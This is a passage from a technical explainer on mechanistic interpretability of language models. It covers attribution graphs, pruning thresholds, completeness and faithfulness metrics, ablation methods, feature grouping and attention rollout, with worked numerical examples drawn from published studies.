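GPT-2's circuit for names contains two heads of this kind, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers. They attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the penalty during training when the model is wrong. In other models, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the cancellation to small groups of neurons, but the groups changed from prompt to prompt. For one head they examined closely, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens. A list of suppressing neurons from one text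 would therefore not reliably identify those in another.

Whether such components survive pruning depends on how the score treats negative contributions. Cancellation can also happen within a single connection, because each connection in an attribution graph is a sum over many routes through attention heads. If one route contributes 3 and another contributes −2.9, the graph contains one connection of 0.1. A lower threshold would show that connection but not the two strong routes behind it. This loss comes from how the graph is built, so a tool would have to split the connection by route to show them.

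Suppression can also remove a node completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case from their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question. Features for familiar names hold these down. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has an activation threshold of zero and receives 4 from the general context of a question. With an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin, it is active. With Michael Jordan, features for the known name contribute −5, so the total is −1 and the feature stays silent. (The numbers are invented.)

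An attribution graph contains only active features. For the question about Michael Jordan, the graph therefore omits the "can't answer" feature and the connection of −5 that suppressed it. That connection may be the largest contribution in this example, and no threshold can restore it. The graph can show where a correct answer came from but not why the model answered instead of declining. The same gap matters when a model invents an answer, because something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features.

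Independent work supports the idea that models have such signals. Ferrando et al. (2024) found directions in models' activations that detect whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By adjusting these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about names it recognised.

A researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but it is hard to find among tens of millions of other inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two. This works well when the researcher already has a good idea of what to compare. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating active features and recording which inactive ones then become active, which would not require knowing what to compare in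 advance.

### Why a head attended where it did

Some components affect a prediction only by changing where other heads attend. GPT-2's circuit for names depends on four such heads. They attend to the second "John" and send the name movers a signal that reduces their attention to both occurrences of that name. When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with one from a different sentence, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Because the four heads redirect attention rather than supply the name "Mary", a graph computed with frozen attention weights would show little or no contribution from them, even though the choice of name depends on them.

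This is also why the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" could not show how a head had found the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by breaking down the attention score, the number that a head computes for each earlier position before converting the results into weights. The score is a product of the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query side) and the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side):

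$$s = x_q^\top W x_k$$

The matrix $W$ belongs to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, with activities $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, then the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \, (u_i^\top W v_j)$$

Suppose a query feature has activity 2, a key feature has activity 3, and the head's match between their directions is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. The full calculation also includes terms for constants and errors. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by the size of their contributions, so a reader can see which combinations led the head to attend to a position.

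For "Aunt Sally", the list shows two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, because features for a first name match features for a title that comes before a name. As a result, "Sally" gains features for "name of an aunt or uncle". At the final "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because of those features. When the researchers suppressed the features only where these later heads used them to decide what to attend to, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

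They had to make this change in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating for the change, as in the Hydra effect.

Kamath and colleagues also record how much of each connection each head carried, which can help to explain why similar features at one word lead to different answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong connections started from similar features at "banana", but they led to a feature for plausible properties when the colour was yellow and to one for discordant statements when it was red. Different sets of heads carried the connections in the two cases, and a graph that merges the heads can't show this difference. When the researchers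 changed the colour features that these heads received, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

The method has substantial costs:

- **Training.** Two features several layers apart can be linked by a number of head-to-head routes that grows exponentially with the distance. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train a separate set of features for the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer.
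- **Accuracy.** With these features, contributions through the feed-forward blocks no longer simply add up, as they do with transcoders. The scores may therefore apply only to the exact prompt under study.
- **Size.** If two positions have 100 active features each, one head's score for that pair of positions has 10,000 terms. In a ten-token text, which has 55 such pairs, it has 550,000. Someone has to rank and cut these terms too, which brings back the problem of weak connections.

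The list also explains the score rather than the attention weight. Since the weights at each position sum to 1, a head may attend to a word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words. The information about those lower scores is available, but a person has to look for it. Error terms still interrupt some explanations. On the multiple-choice question about World War II, the method showed that "correct answer" features drew heads to the option with 1945, but error terms mostly hid how the model had computed those features.

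### When it is safe to leave connections out

Tools still don't need to draw every connection. Most weak ones are probably unimportant, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. Rushing and Nanda use this to defend the search for circuits. If one head has an effect of 1 and a typical head has an effect of 0.01, self-repair could hide half of the first head's effect and the measured effect would still be 50 times the typical one. The argument is weaker for components near the cutoff, and it fails where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers.

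Some connections are also a by-product of how models store information. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two of them have some fixed weight between them, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the largest of these weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to unrelated concepts. When they also took into account how strongly the features were active together across many texts, more of the top connections made sense. But this kind of filter discards the connection between a feature and one it always suppresses, because the two are never active at the same time.

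A researcher can check a suspicious gap by experimenting on the model, but the experiment has to match the suspected mechanism. To find out whether 100 weak connections matter together, the researcher has to ablate them as a group, because removing one at a time would show almost nothing. To find a backup, the researcher has to remove the main component first. For the three name movers, Gong and colleagues' method takes 284 evaluations to cover the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every combination is impractical, since even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 67 million subsets.

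The experiment can also miss some of the same effects as the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues perturb features to check an attribution graph, they keep the attention weights at their original values. A feature that matters only because it changes the attention weights would appear unimportant in both the graph and the test.

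## Measuring what a pruned graph leaves out

Researchers check pruned graphs in three main ways. They add up how much of each node's input the graph still shows, run the model with only the kept parts working normally, or ablate individual parts and compare the damage with the scores those parts were given. A graph can do well on one test and badly on another.

### The completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues compute a completeness score from the attribution graph, without running the model again. For each node in the pruned graph, they calculate the share of its input that comes from other nodes still in the graph. Input from error terms or removed nodes counts as missing. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the prediction.

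In the earlier example with five nodes, A supplied 70% of the output's input, C supplied 90% of A's, and influence pruning kept only A and C. The output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.7. If C is an input token, it needs no inputs of its own, and the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.78$$

A reader can trace less of the prediction back to the text than this suggests. The only remaining path carries 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the output's input. The replacement score, a stricter measure from the same paper, counts only complete paths like this one.

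The completeness and replacement scores diverge as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but after five steps only 33% of the output's input leads back to a token. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". One graph used a cross-layer transcoder and the other used a separate transcoder for each layer. Their completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, probably because paths are longer when each layer has its own transcoder.

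For a prompt that asks for the rest of an acronym, the paper shows what happens to one graph as pruning gets stricter:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The ranking therefore does remove the least useful nodes first. A 27-node graph is small enough to take in at a glance, but it leaves out more than 40% of what the score measures.

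The default pruning settings typically cut the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of connections about 500-fold, so the average number of connections per node falls about 50-fold. Completeness falls by only about 20%. This is good evidence that most connections in a full attribution graph are very weak.

A high score for a pruned graph is limited evidence that the omitted connections don't matter, because the score compares the pruned graph only with the full graph. It doesn't reflect anything the full graph itself lacks, such as an inactive feature or the reason a head attended to a word. Nor does it measure any difference between the replacement model and the original.

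The simplified diagrams in research papers have no score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their hand-made diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit dull but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". They leave it to future work to measure how much information is lost in this last step of simplifying by hand.

### Comparing influence with ablation

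Ablation shows whether the scores in a graph predict anything about the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating the first.

The risk in pruning by influence is that it hides pairs with low influence but a large effect. The paper plots every pair for three prompts, and relatively few are of this kind. Few have high influence but no effect, either. A correlation of 0.72 still leaves about half of the variation in the ranks unexplained ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$), so the order of two features with similar scores is not very reliable.

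The test is also somewhat easy to pass because, with the attention weights held fixed, the experiment is almost certain to confirm any direct connection in the graph. As the researchers point out, the more meaningful test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects correctly. For example, if A excites B and B excites C, ablating A should weaken C as well.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, particularly in the size of the response. This suggests that indirect effects are less reliable along a path through many layers than along a short one, even if every connection in the path has a high score.

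Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect to change the model's answer, so the researchers frequently had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity. In one acronym experiment, suppressing a feature for "say a word with A as its second letter" at the usual strength made only a minor difference, and a clear effect required five times that strength. The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The features in the pruned graph may have the effects their labels suggest, while other parts of the model produce many of the same effects.

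Removing one feature at a time also misses backups and groups of weak features, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Running the model with only the kept part

A faithfulness test asks whether the kept part can produce the behaviour without the rest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. The usual score is

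$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is normally the lead of the right answer over a wrong one in the logits. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the leads are 4, 3.4 and 1, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. The score can rise above 1 or fall below 0.

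*Have Faith in Faithfulness* also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful. This weakens the main evidence for Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which was that the routes contained the heads researchers already knew about.

When the score ranks connections between single neurons, faithful graphs are very large. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for their grammatical agreement task and ranked the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections, far too many to read in a drawing, to get above 80% faithfulness. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but 1,000 neurons can have at most about 500,000 connections, which would make it 20%.

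Keeping whole neurons works far better. The roughly 200 neurons that were enough for the same task can have at most 19,900 connections among themselves, which suggests that cutting individual connections is an inefficient way to find a part of the model that works on its own. Of the three scores Arora and colleagues compared, the best counted only one neuron's direct effect on another, not effects that passed through other neurons.

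*Query Circuits* (2025) searched for circuits that explain a single prompt, which is closer to what an information-flow graph is for. On multiple-choice exam questions, 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama 3.2 1B (1.3%) gave a faithfulness of about 0.6.

The paper also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. The model should fail if the circuit is necessary, and it did. But it failed about equally whichever method had chosen the circuit, even though the methods differed clearly in faithfulness. Removing strong connections apparently damages the model whether or not they explain its answer. The same caution applies to Yu and Xia's ablations in music models.

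(Arora and colleagues call the result of the reverse test "completeness", with 0 as the best value. It has nothing to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To ablate a part, a researcher has to replace its output with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested GPT-2's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the right name, but reasonable variations on the same test gave scores above 100% and below 0%.

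| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of an average over sentences | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement values | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence and then average, instead of the reverse | Higher |

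The version closest to the original description of the circuit, with connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. This means the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did.

A tiny model with a known algorithm shows why there may be no single correct test. The model computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information and makes the model fail, so the connection appears essential only in this second test. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is the best one only relative to a particular kind of ablation. For the sentences about names, setting parts of the model to zero also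 tests how it predicts that a name should come next. Replacing those parts with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model determines which name to predict.

Even with the method fixed, the score varied greatly between sentences. The middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% can therefore hide very high and very low scores that balance each other out. This matters particularly for an information-flow graph because it shows only one sentence.

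Ameisen and colleagues cite these results as an important reason for concern about faithfulness scores. More recent results on the same task also look poor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a gradient to estimate the effect of each of GPT-2's connections and kept the top 5%, repeating this for several variants of the sentences about names. On the variant used to find them, the resulting circuits had faithfulness scores from −0.85, for sentences with three people, to 0.40. Most scores were close to zero or negative, and the circuits generally did no better on other variants.

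Both studies also found that the circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the right name second ("When John and Mary") than on those that mention it first, even though the order makes no difference to the meaning.

### What merging positions hides

Many circuit methods give each head one node for the whole text, so the graph stays the same size however long the text is. GPT-2 small then has 32,491 connections between its parts, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. However, these methods have to combine a connection's scores at different positions before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with combining the scores.

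Scores with opposite signs can cancel. A connection that scores +50 at one position and −48 at another totals 2, so it ranks below a connection that scores 1 at each of three positions. Small scores can also add up. A connection that scores 1 at each of 60 positions outranks one that scores 50 at a single position and 0 elsewhere. This second problem probably gets worse in longer texts because they have more positions to add up.

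To measure the effect of cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2's connections on the names task twice, once letting opposite signs cancel within a sentence and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their connections, compared with 3.9% when the same rule was used on different sets of sentences. For the effect of small scores adding up, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

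Their own method scores every position separately. It also splits each connection between two positions into three, for the value, the key and the query. A circuit can therefore include connections that affect where a head attends, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out. On the task about the years of a war, these circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

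Keeping positions separate makes the full graph much larger, but it can make the subgraph needed to reproduce the model's behavior much smaller. It also makes results from different texts harder to combine, because the same position can play a different role in each. To address this, Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide the texts into labelled spans, such as "subject". Circuits built on these spans were about as faithful as circuits built on spans chosen by people.

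### Comparing rules for what to keep

If a graph has room for only 50 or 100 features, the rule for ranking them matters a great deal. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, compared five such rules on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using cross-layer transcoders. They kept a fixed number of features per prompt, ran the replacement model with only those, and measured how far its next-token probabilities were from the original model's. The table shows the average distance (KL divergence) for Llama on sentences about names, where 0 would mean identical probabilities.

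| Features ranked by | 50 kept | 100 kept | 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Effect of replacing one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Relevance propagated back from the output | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Effect estimated from a gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient estimate plus interactions | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Ranking by activity gave the worst results at every size, which counts against tools that rank neurons or features this way. The differences between the last three rules are small compared with the spread around each average (roughly 0.4 to 0.7). At 400 features or more, these three rules gave nearly the same results.

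Ranking features by actually replacing each one and measuring the result worked well with 50 features but hardly improved after that. Replacing one feature often had no effect, because other features were redundant with it or compensated for the change. On average, only about 255 features per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect, so beyond roughly the first 200, the method ranked features almost at random.

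The fifth rule tries to rescue weak features that matter in combination. For two features, it compares the effect of both together with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\text{interaction} = \mathcal{M}(\{a, b\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{a\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{b\})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is how much of the model's normal performance the features restore. The rule takes features near the cutoff and raises the scores of those that work well with the features already selected. One of them responded to words beginning with "J" and had just missed the cut. Together with a feature for given names, it restored more than the two did separately, by 0.156. With a feature for the name "Jacob", the interaction was −0.375, which suggests that those two carried much of the same information.

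With this rule, 50 features did about as well as 75 chosen by the gradient alone, so connections that are weak individually but matter together are common enough to affect the result. Testing pairs still misses groups that have an effect only when three or more members are present.

Selecting features by any of the better rules is still far more efficient than choosing at random. A random choice needed about 4,000 active features to match 100 chosen by the gradient method. But with 200 features, the best faithfulness on the names task was only 0.43 for Llama and 0.55 for Gemma. The acronym graph above had a completeness score of 0.70 with only 55 nodes. The models and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a completeness score of 0.70 does not mean that the visible nodes could produce 70% of the behaviour by themselves.

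### Choosing the most damaging ablation

Researchers can avoid having to choose an ablation by searching for the most damaging one. If the parts outside a graph don't matter, switching off any combination of them, fully or partly, should not change the answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to search for the combination that does the most damage.

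Their nodes are pieces of the model's weights. They split the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple parts, of which only a few hundred are typically in use on any prompt. They then pruned this set further for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two pruned graphs gave these results:

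| Parts in the graph | Probability of "her", other parts off | Other parts partly off at random | Other parts off in the most damaging way found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The graph with six parts does very well in the ordinary tests. It is also easy to read. One path carries forward the femaleness of "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also worked on a new sentence, "The lady lost her crown", again giving "her" a probability of 0.895. But the adversarial test shows that the prediction depends on much more than these six parts. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, they are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other paths in the model that would predict different words. The ordinary test switches those paths off, so nothing competes with "her".

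Both graphs were more confident than the full model, which was a warning sign even before the adversarial test. The circuit for names was also more confident than the full model in some of the tests by Miller and colleagues. A faithfulness score well above 100% can mean that pruning has removed parts of the computation that worked against the answer.

The second case in the paper is stronger evidence, because it compares the tests with the real model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed one layer's attention outputs at the last position from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from a pruned graph, the ordinary test still gave a probability of about 1, as if the outputs were irrelevant. The adversarial test gave 0.021, close to the full model's result.

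An adversarial test is severe, and the model may never be in the states the optimiser finds, so failing it doesn't make the six parts wrong. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the top two paths in the larger graph. The small graph shows a reader where the main support for "her" came from, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the rest of the model changed. Even the larger graph was incomplete, since the probability fell from 0.586 in the full model to 0.443 in that graph.

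Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects much of the research that finds important subsets of a model by ablating the rest. So far, the direct evidence comes from a few prompts tested on one small model.

### Removing weak attention from the model

The tests above use short prompts, often only a sentence long. Research on sparse attention provides a much larger experiment on long texts. It aims to speed models up by computing only some of the attention connections, so the model must answer without the rest. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that need no retraining on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The methods kept as little as a twentieth of the attention connections on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

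In the largest top-k experiments described earlier, the cut applied only while the model was writing its answer. Nawrot and colleagues also removed connections while the model was first processing the text, which is when it builds up most of the connections in an information-flow graph. How much accuracy suffered depended on the task:

| Kind of task | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One question with the answer in one place | A reading test about one document among many | Little loss with 1/20 of the connections |
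| Several questions about different places | Answering 16 questions about chapters of a story | Substantial loss with 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Scattered clues or a large amount of relevant text | Finding the chapters in which nobody buys anything | Loss with 1/2 to 1/3 for some methods |

A cut that is harmless for finding one fact can therefore ruin performance on a task that draws on the whole text. The researchers note that an average over tasks would hide this difference.

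In longer texts, more of the connections could be removed for the same loss in performance. Nawrot and colleagues averaged scores across the tasks and calculated what share of the full model's average was lost with each cut. When a twentieth of the connections were kept, the loss was about 33% at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To keep the loss near 20% in the shorter texts, the methods needed about a tenth of the connections at 16,000 tokens and a fifteenth at 32,000.

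These shares come to roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 earlier tokens for a position at the end of the text. When the text length quadrupled, the number of connections needed per position only doubled. If a graph followed the same pattern, its total number of connections would grow roughly with $T^{1.5}$, slower than the $T^2$ growth of a percentile rule but faster than the linear growth of a top-k rule. The pattern was less regular for a stricter target of 10%, so the exponent is only a rough guide.

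While the model was processing the text, a method that kept a set share of each head's attention did no better than one that gave every head the same number of connections, and sometimes did worse. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that this is because attention sinks take up much of the target share and crowd out the many small weights that carry information.

These results apply only indirectly to drawings. A drawing shows the original run, but sparse attention, like the top-k experiments, changes the computation. Later layers receive different inputs, and backup components may compensate for the removed connections, so a correct answer doesn't prove that those connections had no role in the original run.

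At 64,000 tokens, a twentieth of one head's connections is still about 100 million. We can infer very little from good accuracy with that many connections about a graph with a few hundred lines.

The experiments may make weak connections look more important than they are, because some of the lost accuracy may come from poor selection. To save time, the methods often keep or drop whole blocks of tokens, or choose the same tokens for every position, instead of picking connections one by one. They also select by estimated attention weight, which can miss a connection with a small weight but a long value vector. A slower tool that scored every connection separately might need to keep fewer.

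## Other ways to make long-text graphs readable

Besides pruning a graph, a tool can draw several nodes as one, add up all the paths from each word, or show only part of the graph at a time. Some researchers have instead changed the model itself so that it has fewer connections to draw. Each of these methods simplifies the graph but also hides something.

### Drawing several nodes as one

Ameisen and colleagues simplify their paper's diagrams by grouping nodes with a similar role into supernodes, each drawn as one box. In one example, a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. On this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so one box labelled "Digital" can replace them.

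The simplest way to draw connections between supernodes is to add up the connections between their members. If $S$ and $T$ are two supernodes,

$$A_{S \to T} = \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in T} A_{s \to t}$$

If three "Digital" features contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 to a "say D" feature, the supernode that groups them has a single connection of 3.5 to that feature, the sum of their contributions. Grouping 1,000 nodes into 20 supernodes reduces the maximum number of connections from 499,500 to 190.

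The sum is misleading when the members' contributions have opposite signs. If the third feature contributed −3, the total would be zero and the line would disappear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer groups whose members promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. A supernode also hides the connections between its members. Because a supernode can span several layers, two supernodes can feed each other, as the Copenhagen and Denmark features did in the earlier example. The drawing can then contain a loop even though the model only runs forwards.

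The right grouping also depends on the question. On a prompt about capital letters, the three "Digital" features might have different roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their output directions or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They grouped the nodes by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph.

### Letting a program form the groups

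Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they behave on related prompts. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", their method works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts, such as Texas and capital, and writes four or five short probe prompts about them.
2. The program runs the probes and records where each feature in the graph is most active.
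3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. It may detect one word, detect a family of related words, respond to a relationship, or promote a particular next word.
4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

Across the probes, one feature was active on words that came just before "capital", including "the" and "as", so the program named it "Say (capital)". In the original prompt alone, it looked like a detector for "is", the word on which it was most active.

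The graph came from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and contained 1,182 features. The rules put 458 of them into eight supernodes. The result had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a graph that people had made for the same prompt. This comparison favors the program because the score depends on which features the graph includes, not on how they are grouped, and the human graph had only 21 features.

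A fairer test is to suppress or amplify the features in a group and check how the model's answer changes. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas to try to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so both tests used automatic groups for the other state. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of group worked for at most 6 states, and amplifying random features never worked.

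The method did less well on some other subjects. It redirected the answer in 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of book characters, but only 42% of pairs of products and 19% of pairs of paintings. The success criterion was also lenient, because a pair counted if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the program searched for a strength that would make it work. The groups clearly contain features that affect the answer, but the tests are weaker evidence that each label is right.

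*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of features in the same group cancelling each other out. Features with similar inputs often pushed the answer in opposite directions. The program compares two features by the input words that drive them and by the output words they promote, and counts them as similar only if both comparisons are positive. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 14% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

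A simpler option is to have a language model group the features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature. The model named groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or removed groups. On 100 questions with a hidden middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, it found a group for that step 97 times. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely. Grouping cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

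The language model is not given a feature's layer, position or connections, so it can group together features that do different jobs at different depths. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. In the larger graphs, it placed about 208 features in roughly eight groups and left well over half of all features ungrouped. This kind of grouping therefore also prunes the graph, but it relies on a language model's judgement of relevance instead of a score.

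At this price, a researcher can label many graphs and look for surprising ones. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had another model select 10, and found two interesting ones by hand. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" led to the prediction "Fork". Features about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests the model was already preparing to name a river.

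### Merging positions

A graph can also merge positions by using one node for each feature, however many positions the feature is active at. *DifFRACT* does this for a version of the image-generating model FLUX.1 with 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Each graph explains a single feature, and the table gives the median number of connections.

| Stage | Graphs for image features | Graphs for text features |
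|---|---|---|
| Before grouping | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After grouping | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Grouping cut the number of connections about fivefold for image features and threefold for text features. Pruning then cut it by a further factor of 17 and 7, respectively. The final graphs still had a median of 310 and 493 nodes, with far too many connections to read at once. Much of the reduction in nodes came from error terms and inputs, which appear at many positions, rather less from merging features.

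Merging positions can hide the cancellation between them that Haklay and colleagues measured in GPT-2. *DifFRACT* builds the graph with separate positions and merges them afterwards, because otherwise the program might never explore a source whose contributions cancel.

It also stores a map of where each feature was active. For "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of a "red" feature included three features for "left", whose maps showed activity on the phrase about the house. When the two objects were swapped in the prompt, features for "right" replaced them. The maps restore the location that merging removed, but they show a feature's activity, not the sign of its effect, so they don't show when effects cancel out.

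The share of the computation that a merged graph explains also varies. In the pruned graphs for text features, other features supplied an average of 84% of the target's input. In those for image features, other features supplied only 46%, and error terms supplied another 30%.

### Adding up all the paths

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, draws no connections. It gives each input token one score for its contribution to the final position, adding up every path between them. After averaging the heads in each layer, the method mixes the grid of attention weights $A_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the carry-over connections, and multiplies the layers together:

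$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

The last row of $R$ contains the scores for the prediction. The table shows invented attention weights for the text "Cats often drink" in a two-layer model, with the mixed weights in brackets.

| Layer and position | To "Cats" | To "often" | To "drink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Cats" | 1 (1) | – | – |
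| Layer 1, "often" | 0.6 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.7) | – |
| Layer 1, "drink" | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.8) |
| Layer 2, "drink" | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.6) |

Information from "Cats" can reach the final position in three ways. It can stay in place and move in the second layer (1 × 0.1 = 0.10), pass through "often" (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or move in the first layer and stay there (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). The score for "Cats" is the total, 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.27 for "often" and 0.48 for "drink". The second layer's attention weights alone would make "often" three times as important as "Cats", but much of what "often" passes on came from "Cats".

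Rollout needs no threshold, and it counts weak connections as well as strong ones. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 scores, which a tool can display by shading the words. But a reader who sees 0.25 for "Cats" can't tell whether the information came directly or through "often", or at which layer it moved. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the content of the vectors. Its scores are never negative, so it can't show one path working against another.

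The equal mix of attention and carry-over is another weakness. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024) argues that this mix greatly overestimates the influence of earlier tokens. It instead weights the two parts by the lengths of their vectors. If the carry-over part made up 90% of each vector in the example, the score for "Cats" would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04.

Rollout also favours the beginning of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so a path traced back from the prediction stays at the first position once it gets there. If a model had 12 layers, all with the mixed weights of layer 1 in the table, "Cats" would get 88% of the final score, although "drink" gives it an attention weight of only 0.2 in each layer. According to *RIFT* (2026), Abnar and Zuidema expected this bias and suggested correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token. *RIFT* compared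 such scores with the effect of replacing input tokens, and found that effect nearly independent of position.

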